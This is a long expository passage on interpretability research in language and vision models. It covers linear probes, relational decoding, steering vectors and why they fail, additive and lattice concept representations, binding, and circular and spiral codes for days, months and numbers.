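This makes the linear representation hypothesis hard to test. A probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong concept, and someone who keeps redefining the concept may eventually find a version that works. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a model of gravity with a neuron that outputs the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. The new definition in Othello is more convincing than an arbitrary one because it is simple, follows from the rules and works for all the squares.

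### Place and time

In a board game, researchers can list every possible state. Gurnee and Tegmark applied the same method to models trained on ordinary text, using three datasets of places and three of dates. Their measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. These are the scores on new examples for linear probes 60% of the way through the smallest and largest LLaMA 2 models they tested:

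| Names in the dataset | Number | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

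More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better and sometimes did worse. Probes on Pythia, a family of smaller open models, scored lower. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that this is because Pythia was trained on about a seventh as much text. Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made almost no difference to the scores, but putting ten random tokens there lowered them noticeably.

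A probe can predict latitude with a high R² even if the model doesn't represent latitude. Suppose the model has only a direction for each country, such as "in France" and "in Japan". The probe could then weight each direction by the country's rough latitude, 46 for France and 36 for Japan, which it would learn from the labels rather than from the model. It would predict the same latitude for every French town and still score well, since most of the variation in latitude across the world is between countries.

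To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probes. A probe fitted without any French places cannot have learned the weight for France. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong absolute position. For New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from random.

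The results for dates were better. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark also left out one type of entity at a time, to see whether, for example, towns and lakes share a direction for latitude. For the world dataset the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147, so the probes mostly worked on the type left out. For songs, films and books it rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

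These tests are evidence against a code made only of separate countries, but they don't rule out one with broader categories, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. If a model has directions for "Europe", "Mediterranean" and "Spanish-speaking", a probe could locate Spain roughly even if it was trained without any Spanish towns.

### From a country to its capital

Much of what a language model knows links a subject to an object, as in France and Paris or Miles Davis and the trumpet. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, examined how a model gets from one to the other. Take the text "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation for "Davis" at an intermediate layer, and let o be the last-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. If F stands for their combined effect,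 so that o = F(s), then near a particular subject s_0

> F(s) ≈ F(s_0) + W·(s − s_0)

where W is the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly. This holds for any smooth function as long as s stays close to s_0. The surprising possibility is that one W could serve all the subjects of a relation, however different they are. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and the remaining constant over eight examples for each relation, which gives

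> o ≈ β·W·s + b

They added the factor β, which was 2.25 for the model GPT-J in their editing tests, because the averaged W consistently underestimated how much o changes. The constant offset between countries and capitals is a special case of this formula, in which W leaves s unchanged and only b changes it. The full formula matched the model better than an offset alone.

W comes from the model's own derivatives, so no separate probe could memorise the answers, although Hernandez and colleagues chose the best layer for each relation. They scored each formula by its faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which it gives the same first token as the full model. Their data covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations.

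GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried agreed with it more than 6% of the time. They tested only facts that the model got right, so missing knowledge cannot explain the failure. The linear methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. One explanation they offer is that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

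The constant b seems to specify the relation, while the term β·W·s seems to supply information about the country. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) tested the formula in the model OLMo 3 7B, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The formula for capitals got 12 of the capitals right. It still got 12 right when the researchers replaced its β·W·s term with the one from the formula for largest cities, but it got none right when they used b alone.

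A weakness of the score is that it counts only the first token of the answer. For 54 of the 91 people in the data on universities, the first token OLMo predicts is "University", so a formula that always produced this token would be 59% faithful without holding any information about who studied where.

### Why some relations are linear

One possible explanation is how often the pairs occur together in the training text, which Merullo and colleagues linked to linear relations in 2025. Far more texts mention France and Paris together than mention a given company and its head. Lee and colleagues, who describe the finding, consider it an open question whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear code or only accompanies it.

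Rohweder and colleagues used document counts from OLMo's training data to study 28 relations. Faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for people's fathers to 87.5% for capitals. Its rank correlation was 0.46 with how often the subject and object occur together, 0.57 with how often the object occurs at all, and 0.14 with how often the subject does. With 28 relations, the gap between 0.46 and 0.57 could easily be chance, but common objects may matter as much as common pairs.

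They also found a predictor of faithfulness that doesn't use the relation. They gave the model the neutral prompt "France is known for" and used its derivatives to estimate which words the activation for "France" makes likely. They then checked how high the model's answer to the actual question ranked among those words. Across the 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. They interpret this to mean that a relation looks linear when its answer is already prominent in the activation for the subject, before the text has asked for it. For example, Paris is one of the first things associated with France, but a person's father is rarely one of the first things associated with that person.

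The correlation varied between models and was only 0.43 for GPT-J. There are also exceptions within OLMo. A formula for the gender of a first name works well, even though nobody is "known for" having a male name, because there are only two possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues also scored the formulas against whatever the model answered, right or wrong, so some of the low faithfulness for fathers may come from answers that were guesses. They chose the layer and β on the same subjects they scored, so their faithfulness figures are probably somewhat too high.

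### Testing against chance

Reizinger and colleagues (2025), whose work Lee and colleagues describe, turned the question into a formal statistical test. They used photographs that people had annotated with yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the object was large or in an unusual position. They took activations from the second-to-last layers of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and tested the null hypothesis that linear readouts predict the attributes no better than chance.

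Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the activations carry some linearly readable information about the attribute, but not how much. A readout's accuracy can be highly significant statistically even when the readout is almost useless. For example, if half of 10,000 photographs show a large object, a readout that is right 52% of the time beats chance by four standard errors, and guessing would do as well in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts.

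A probe can also beat chance when the network doesn't encode the attribute linearly. The Othello probe for black and white, at 75% accuracy, would easily do so even though it mostly distinguished empty squares from occupied ones. A probe on the untrained network would beat chance as well. To rule out these explanations, the researcher needs a stricter null hypothesis, such as that the probe does no better than one on the untrained network.

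Guo and colleagues (2025), also in the survey, found that attributes such as gender, age and occupation lined up with directions better in the real data than in versions with the attributes shuffled among the activations. This comparison serves as a random-label control, which rules out the possibility that any labels would match equally well.

Lee and colleagues object more generally that such tests can only reject a specific alternative. To choose that alternative, the researcher has to assume what activations would look like without linear codes, which nobody knows. For example, rejecting the hypothesis that activations follow a bell-shaped distribution does not rule out countless other distributions that have nothing to do with concepts. Some of the tests also assume a particular distribution for the hidden factors behind the data, which is hard to justify for photographs or text.

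### Readable information that the network may not use

A probe uses only the variation in the activations that helps predict the label, so even a perfect probe can rely on a direction that accounts for very little of the total variation. Ivanova and colleagues recommend also fitting the reverse model, which predicts the activations from the concept, to measure how much of their variation the concept explains.

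More seriously, a probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe reads. In an experiment cited by Ivanova and colleagues, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) inserted a property at random into half of a network's inputs. Probes could decode the property from the activations even though it was irrelevant to the network's task.

Hernandez and colleagues found that the right answer can often be read from a model's activations even when the model writes a wrong one. They gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and had it complete the same sentence a third time. Over 11,891 prompts, the model almost always repeated the falsehood and gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied their linear formula to the activation for the subject's last mention (here, "England"), the top answer was the true one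 in 54% of cases.

In Othello, Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which probes get the whole board right with the first layer at which the correct legal moves can be read off. From about the middle of the game, the moves can sometimes be read at an earlier layer than the whole board, and this happens more often towards the end. The network can't be deriving those early predictions from a complete board. Most squares are full by then, so a simpler rule about the few empty ones may be enough. The probes are still accurate for most squares at this stage, but Nanda and colleagues had to edit the activations to show that the board representation still affected the moves.

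## Adding and combining concept directions

A probe leaves the network unchanged, so it cannot show whether later layers depend on the information it detects. Steering tests this more directly, because the researcher adds a vector to the activation and observes how the model behaves. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied contrastive activation addition, a common way of making such vectors, on 36 behaviours in LLaMA 2 7B Chat, the dialogue version of Meta's model.

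One of the behaviours is preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. A typical prompt offers $10 now or $100 in a week, as options A and B. Braun ran every prompt through the model twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and saved the activation at the answer letter in layer 13 of 32. The steering vector is the average difference

> s = (1/n)·Σ_i ( h⁺_i − h⁻_i )

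where h⁺_i is the activation for prompt i with the impatient answer and h⁻_i the one with the patient answer. This is the same as the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. The two activations in a pair come from the same question, so its topic largely cancels. The letters cancel as well, provided that A is the impatient answer about as often as B.

Steering adds λ·s to the activation h in that layer at every token the model generates. λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the model towards patience. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other prompts with no answer filled in.

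Successful steering is stronger evidence that a model uses a direction than a probe's accuracy is. A probe could read impatience accurately from the activation even if the later layers ignored the direction s, but adding s would then have no effect on the output. If adding s makes the model start choosing the $10, something in the later layers must respond to it. In the Othello network, for example, Nanda and colleagues changed the predicted moves by adding and subtracting the directions for "mine" and "yours".

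However, a vector can steer a model without representing a concept. Braun describes a 2022 experiment in which Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to search for vectors that would make GPT-2 write particular sentences. The model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, but GPT-2 is unlikely to have a concept for each of them. A mean difference is better evidence because the researcher computes it from activations, without searching for a vector that produces the desired output. An effect at a small λ is also more informative about how the model normally works than one at a large λ. Panickssery and colleagues, who introduced contrastive activation addition, found that large values of λ made the text worse. One explanation Braun considers is that a large push moves the activation outside the range that training prepared the later layers to handle.

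### From word analogies to sums of attributes

Researchers were adding and subtracting word vectors long before they steered language models. In the best-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". An analogy test turns this into a score. For a question such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", the researcher computes

> h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

and takes the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result.

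Lee and colleagues note that GloVe scored 75% on one analogy test but below 30% on a larger one, which suggests that its vectors support some relations much better than others. An answer counts as correct if the right word is nearer than the rest of the vocabulary to the point that the sum predicts, even if it is still far from that point.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, cite the complaint that the famous analogies are cherry-picked. Their own test uses every combination of attributes in a dataset. One dataset has 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, such as a request for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark. Each comes with three or four labels out of 47, in this case "location", "theater name" and "genre". The researchers turned each sentence into a single vector (an embedding) and averaged the vectors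 for each of the 90 combinations of labels. They then fitted one vector per label so that

> h(location, theater name, genre) ≈ x_location + x_theater + x_genre

and likewise for the other combinations. They left out one combination at a time and predicted its average by adding the label vectors fitted to the rest. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the labels shuffled among the sentences.

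| Model | Cosine with the true vector | Same, labels shuffled | True vector among the five nearest | Same, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |

The sums clearly have some predictive power for combinations they were not fitted to, but in over 40% of cases the true vector is not among the top five of 90 candidates. LLaMA's high cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because its vectors all point in similar directions and even shuffled labels give 0.815.

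Guo and colleagues also followed BERT, an earlier language model, through training and concluded that additivity emerges from training. Their retrieval scores support this less well, since the true vector was among the five nearest in 44% of cases before any training and 48% after two million steps. Sentences about a film's genre tend to share words such as "movie", and a network with random weights preserves some of that overlap, so part of the additivity probably comes from the sentences themselves. The averaging also removes details specific to a single sentence, so the result concerns typical requests of each kind.

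In embeddings of 6,040 people based on their film ratings, the same method predicted the average vector for a left-out combination of gender and age with a cosine of 0.97. The cosine was only 0.44 for word vectors built from a root and suffixes, as in "weight" + "y" + "ly" for "weightily". Even at the best possible length, such a prediction accounts for only about 19% (0.44²) of the true vector's squared length. Sums should also fail for expressions like "hot dog", whose meaning does not come from the meanings of its parts.

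### "And" and "or" over concepts

A sum can represent that several concepts are present, but it has no obvious way to express that something is a bird *or* a mammal. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes to get both "and" and "or" from directions with thresholds. Each attribute m, such as "has feathers", has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m, and an object with vector h has the attribute if

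> h·d_m ≥ τ_m

This condition cuts the space in two, and the objects with the attribute lie on one side. A concept is a list of attributes, and its region is where all the conditions hold. If "bird" requires feathers and egg-laying, and "hunter" requires catching prey, then "bird and hunter" requires all three. For "or", Xiong uses the most specific concept that covers both concepts, which keeps only the attributes they share. With these two operations, the concepts form a lattice.

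Xiong proves that such a lattice exists, but the proof works for any table of objects and attributes, including a random one, so only experiments can show whether language models have the right lattice. Xiong tested this with animals, plants, foods, events and mental concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that records which concepts are kinds of other concepts. Xiong used the language model GPT-4o to supply the attributes and label which objects had them.

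In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, directions and thresholds recovered these attributes with F1 scores (which penalise both misses and false alarms) of 70% to 83%. Random directions scored 45% to 50%. Predicting whether one concept is a kind of another was harder, with scores of 57% to 77%. For plants in Mistral 7B, a simpler method based on average vectors scored 61%, compared with 57% for directions and thresholds.

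The results for "and" are harder to interpret. Xiong ranked candidate words for pairs of concepts and reported better rankings than two baselines. The top answers for "dog or wolf" include "canine" and "predator", which cover both animals. The top answers for "horse and zebra" are "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra, and "cat and lion" gives "kitten" and "tiger". The answers for "and" are words for similar animals, whereas a true "and" should return animals that belong to both categories, if any exist.

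The scoring formula may be partly responsible. For "and", it takes the smaller of the two concepts' values on each attribute, which describes what they have in common. By Xiong's definition, an animal that is both a bird and a hunter must have all the attributes of both, so the larger value would be the natural choice. The smaller value fits "or" better. Xiong also did not change any activations, so the experiments don't show whether the models use these regions.

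### Which colour goes with which shape

Neither sums nor lists of attributes specify which property belongs to which object. If an activation is only the sum of its concepts, then

> red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle

and a scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same activation as one with a blue square and a red circle. This is the binding problem, and no readout can solve it afterwards, linear or not, because the two activations are identical.

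A transformer can avoid the problem because it has a separate vector for each token. Attention can add "red" to the vector at the word "square" and "blue" to the vector at "circle". Each vector is still a sum, but the concepts added at the same position belong to the same object. Image models can do the same, since they cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token.

Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, tested how well several image models separate objects in this way. They used photographs that contained, for example, a cat or a dog together with a chair or a couch, and balanced the combinations so that a cat did not make a chair more likely. They then used linear probes to identify each object from the patches it covered and also from the patches the other object covered.

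In the later layers, an object's own patches gave the best information about it, but the other object could still be identified from them far more often than by chance, so the separation was incomplete. A convolutional version of the model CLIP mixed the objects less than the transformers did. The models' summary token, which usually represents the whole image, favoured the main objects and did poorly on background objects in every model except the large version of CLIP.

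These probes only identify kinds of objects, so they could not detect a model swapping the colours of the cat and the chair. Khajuria and colleagues cite a separate benchmark on which CLIP and another model, BLIP, attached properties to the wrong objects.

When several objects share one vector, the network needs another solution, and could use different directions for "the first object is red" and "the second object is red". For example, colour could be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The plain sum adds the two colours together and the two shapes together, while the code with separate directions stores the first object's colour and shape followed by the second's.

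| Scene, in order | Plain sum | Separate directions for each object | Is the square red? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | Yes |
| Blue circle, red square | (0, 0) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | Yes |
| Blue square, red circle | (0, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | No |
| Red circle, blue square | (0, 0) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | No |

The longer code distinguishes all four scenes and is still a sum of fixed directions. A linear probe can use the first number to tell whether the first object is red, but no linear probe can tell whether the square is red. The two "yes" vectors add to zero, and so do the two "no" vectors, so any weighted sum of the code's numbers has the same average for both answers. The answer depends on the product of colour and shape, much as the colour of an Othello disc depended on whose it was and whose turn it was.

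The network could also give each combination its own direction, such as one for "red square". Then a linear probe can answer the question, but ten colours and ten shapes need 100 directions instead of 20. Superposition can fit more of these directions into the same number of dimensions if few combinations occur at once. Similarly, linear probes of the Othello network find a separate set of directions for each of the 64 squares, which keeps "mine" on one square distinct from "mine" on another. This works because the board has a fixed set of squares, whereas a text can introduce any number of new objects.

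These solutions can all store information linearly, but they differ in what a linear readout can recover. Using the information can also require nonlinear steps. For instance, to find the colour of the square, an attention head has to select the right token, which it does nonlinearly by comparing vectors through their dot products. Copying the colour from that token is then linear.

### When steering fails

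If an activation is a sum of concept vectors, adding the same vector should strengthen the concept in every input. Braun tested how often this holds. Each test prompt has two possible answers, and Braun measured how much steering with λ = 1 increases the desired answer's logit (its score before the softmax) relative to the other's.

On average, steering made the desired answer more likely, but it made it less likely for about a third of the prompts. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For the six behaviours where steering worked best, it raised the log-odds of the desired answer by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the format of the training prompts. This multiplies the odds by roughly 8 to 23. Even for these behaviours, steering made the desired answer less likely for 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts.

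Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering would work. One is how closely the individual differences h⁺_i − h⁻_i point in the same direction as their average, s. If all the differences have length L, their average cosine with s is |s|/L, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel and leave a shorter average. Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as s for the most steerable behaviours (an average cosine of about 0.5) and more than four times as long for the least steerable (an average cosine below 0.25).

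The other predictor is how well the activations with and without the behaviour separate along s. Braun measured this with the discriminability index

> d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √( (v⁺ + v⁻)/2 )

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the two groups' average positions along s, and v⁺ and v⁻ are their variances. With two equally large bell-shaped groups, a threshold halfway between them misclassifies about 2% of examples when d′ is 4 and 31% when d′ is 1. Higher values went with larger effects and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way.

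Part of the relation with effect size may come from the length of s. Braun did not rescale the vectors, so behaviours whose differences disagreed in direction also got a shorter vector and weaker steering. Vector length cannot easily explain the prompts that moved the wrong way, since making a vector slightly longer should usually not change the sign of its effect.

Braun also tried seven formats for the training prompts, some with instructions or worked examples. For the same behaviour, the cosines between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were nearly perpendicular. Still, the vectors worked about equally well on average, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the others. Braun infers that the difficult behaviours have no single direction to find, so better training prompts are unlikely to solve the problem. The low cosines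 also make it hard to justify calling any one of these vectors *the* direction for a behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and to 38 datasets that cover personality, truthfulness and safety. They raised and lowered λ and measured steerability as the slope of the resulting change in the logits. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

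> SNR = |s|² / ( V⁺ + V⁻ )

where V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behaviour, summed over all dimensions. Across the six models, this ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model and stayed at 0.74 when they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. The agreement between individual differences and s did almost as well. The number of dimensions that the differences effectively occupied was a poor predictor.

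To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known concept direction plus other concept vectors chosen at random. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well s matched the true direction. It had a correlation of only −0.33 with the number of other active concepts and was unrelated to the largest overlap between concept vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore suggest that steering works to the extent that the mean difference recovers the true direction.

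This explanation differs from Braun's. The artificial data were built to contain a true direction, so the experiment cannot show whether the difficult behaviours in a real model have one. Braun found that for most behaviours, vectors from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with those from 500, so more examples of the same kind would change them little. Noise from too few examples is therefore probably not the only problem. The training pairs may also differ consistently in something other than the behaviour. For example, if the impatient answers are also more cheerful, s will include cheerfulness however many pairs one collects.

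It is also unclear whether better geometry causes better steering. Braun found that adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the individual differences agree more closely, but no prompt format clearly steered better. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Both studies scored steering by which of two given answers the model chose, and this two-answer format may account for some failures. Tan and colleagues, whose earlier work Braun builds on, found that models' preferences for particular answer letters explained part of the unreliability.

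### Why a readout is not automatically a steering vector

Since a probe finds a direction that separates examples with and without a concept, it may seem natural to steer with the probe's weights. Yao and colleagues explain why this can go wrong. Suppose we change the coordinates of an activation from h to A·h + t, where A is an invertible table of weights and t is a constant shift, and adjust the rest of the network so that its outputs stay the same. An offset v and a readout w then follow different rules:

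> v becomes A·v
>
> w becomes A^(−T)·w

Here A^(−T) is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The shift t cancels in the offset because an offset is the difference between two activations. In the readout, a change in the constant b compensates for t.

These rules explain the earlier example of a stretched axis. Stretching the first axis by a factor of two changes the offset (1, 1) to (2, 1) and the readout (1, 1) to (0.5, 1).

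Before the stretch, steering with the readout was the same as steering with the offset. Afterwards, adding the readout (0.5, 1) moves the activation in a different direction from adding the offset (2, 1). In the original coordinates, the readout moves it along (0.25, 1), about 31 degrees away from the correct direction. Both versions of the network compute the same outputs from the same inputs, but the probe's weights steer only the original correctly, while the offset works in both.

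In a transformer's attention heads, the angles between query vectors depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A head compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another by taking their dot product. Doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key can change the angles between queries, but it leaves every dot product the same. Yao and colleagues point out that this rescaling does not affect the residual stream, so it is not a reason to avoid measuring angles there.

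The difference also appears in how researchers compute the two vectors. The mean difference s follows the rule for offsets. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to find a readout, uses

> w = Σ⁻¹·s

where Σ describes how the activations within each group vary. Suppose s is (1, 1), the entries vary independently, and the first entry has 100 times the variance of the second. The readout is then proportional to (0.01, 1), since a good classifier puts little weight on a noisy entry. That does not mean the concept barely affects this entry. Steering with w would leave the first entry almost unchanged, although the concept normally changes both entries equally.

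The direction used to read a concept from a model's activations can also be used to steer the model if it is close enough to the direction that changes the concept, as the Othello experiments show. Some vectors can make a model perform a task even though a decoder can't identify the task from them.

A single experiment can use a vector in both ways. Yao and colleagues give the example of Arditi and colleagues, who computed a mean difference for refusal, the tendency to decline a request. They added it to activations in one intervention, and in another they removed the component along it:

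> h − (h·u)·u

where u is the same vector rescaled to length 1. When they add the vector, its length matters, while the removal depends only on its direction. The removal also uses u twice, as a readout in h·u and as an offset in the subtraction. In the stretched example, the offset (2, 1) and the readout (0.5, 1) are about 37 degrees apart, so this operation would not set the readout to zero. To do that while moving only along the offset, one would have to subtract (w·h / w·v)·v, which keeps the two vectors separate and gives the same result in any coordinates.

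## Concepts that are not stored along a single direction

Steering with one vector assumes that a concept varies along a line. This assumption suits a concept that ranges between two extremes, such as impatience and patience, but the days of the week repeat in a cycle. Engels and colleagues found that the activations for the days lie around a circle in the language models GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

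### Days and months on a circle

If the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle with Monday at 0 degrees, each day is 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4, past the one before. Friday is four days after Monday, at 205.7 degrees. Adding five days adds 257.1 degrees, for a total of 462.9, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn. That is two days past Monday, so Friday plus five days is Wednesday.

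A single axis loses this structure. If we keep only each day's coordinate along the axis through Monday (the cosine of its angle), three pairs of days coincide:

| Days | Coordinate along Monday's axis |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

Tilting the axis slightly gives the seven days different values, but moving on by a day then raises the value for some days and lowers it for others. A steering vector cannot express "the next day" either, because it adds the same offset to every day, and the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point 154 degrees apart. Multiplying every day's vector by the same rotation does give the next day, so the relation fits the formula W·s + b that Hernandez and colleagues used for relations.

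Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder needs many directions to cover a circle, so they grouped its directions by cosine similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. A plane could also hold two unrelated one-dimensional concepts, such as latitude and longitude. To test for this, they measured whether any rotation of the axes would make the two coordinates independent, or split them into concepts that never occur together. The coordinates of a circle are never independent, because each restricts the other under any rotation. The three circles ranked between 9th and 28th among 1,000 GPT-2 groups on a score combining the two measures.

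To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, although it has the circles too. For Mistral and Llama, the researchers then fitted a probe for the cosine and sine of the day's angle. They moved the activation at the day's token to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. The later layers can therefore get the day in the question from the circle alone.

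### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers have an order, like points on a line, but their digits repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They approximated the activation for a number a between 0 and 99 by

> h(a) ≈ C·( a, cos(360°·a/T), sin(360°·a/T), … ), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fitted table of weights. With a single T this would be a spiral that makes one turn every T numbers as it rises. With four, it works like four dials that share one line, and it describes each number with nine values.

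They tested the formula by running a model on an addition problem with one number changed, then inserting the fitted activation for the original number. In GPT-J this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. Activations rebuilt from the nine directions along which they varied most raised it by 6.13, and activations fitted with a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A spiral fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

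The spiral allows a model to add numbers by adding angles, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call the "Clock" algorithm. For 27 + 38, on the circle that repeats every ten numbers, 27 is at 252 degrees and 38 is at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every hundred numbers, the angles are 97.2 and 136.8 degrees, and their sum of 234 degrees is the position of 65. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a little noise could turn 65 into 64 or 66. On the ten-number circle they are 36 degrees apart, which is enough to identify the last digit as 5.

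In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 copy the two spirals to the last token. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 14–18 then build the spiral for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. Turning a dial by a fixed amount is a linear operation, but adding two numbers that both vary requires products:

> cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the perceptrons use identities like this one, but they could not isolate the step in the model, so the evidence for the spiral is stronger than the evidence for how the model adds with it. The spiral is also incomplete, since it recovered less of the answer than the nine main directions did for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

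### From August to February

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism as for ordinary addition, rather than turning the circle of months halfway round, which would also give the answer.

To study how a model adds a number of months to a given month, researchers searched the activation at the last token for small subspaces that carry the month, the number to add, or the answer. A subspace counted as carrying the month if replacing its contents with those from another prompt changed the answer to match. Just before the perceptron in layer 18 of 32, these replacements worked more than 95% of the time for both the month and the number to add. Just after it, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage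 points, while replacing the answer worked every time. Yet probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22–25.

Transferring activations between tasks gives more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. The researchers also did the reverse, inserting the relevant part of the activation for "six months after August" into an addition problem. Transfers in this direction gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never the name of a month. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both sums correspond to March and would share one position on a circle of twelve months.

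The model sometimes computes the right sum but fails to convert it into a month. On the month questions it answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the transfer still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in the layer's perceptron. These neurons fall into groups that match dials with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, none of which is the length of a week or a year.

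These results do not contradict the intervention by Engels and colleagues, which changed the model's starting day or month. The circle can supply the month even if the model does the arithmetic elsewhere. So finding a circle and showing that it affects the answer does not show that the model computes by rotating it.

### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues also found that, on Mistral's circle of days, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time rather than only seven separate days.

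Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activation along this curve shifted the model's answer through the days in order, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours. On an ideal circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 radii from the centre, where no day stands out. A steering vector at half strength therefore does not necessarily produce half the change.

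Models can also represent concepts that don't repeat in a cycle along a curve. For people's ages, distances along the fitted curve correlated at 0.999 with differences in the model's output probabilities, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering in layer 2 of the same model. There the output changed in seven steps, staying almost constant near each day and changing quickly between days. They attribute the smooth result in layer 28 to that layer being close to the output, where changing the activation changes the scores fairly directly.

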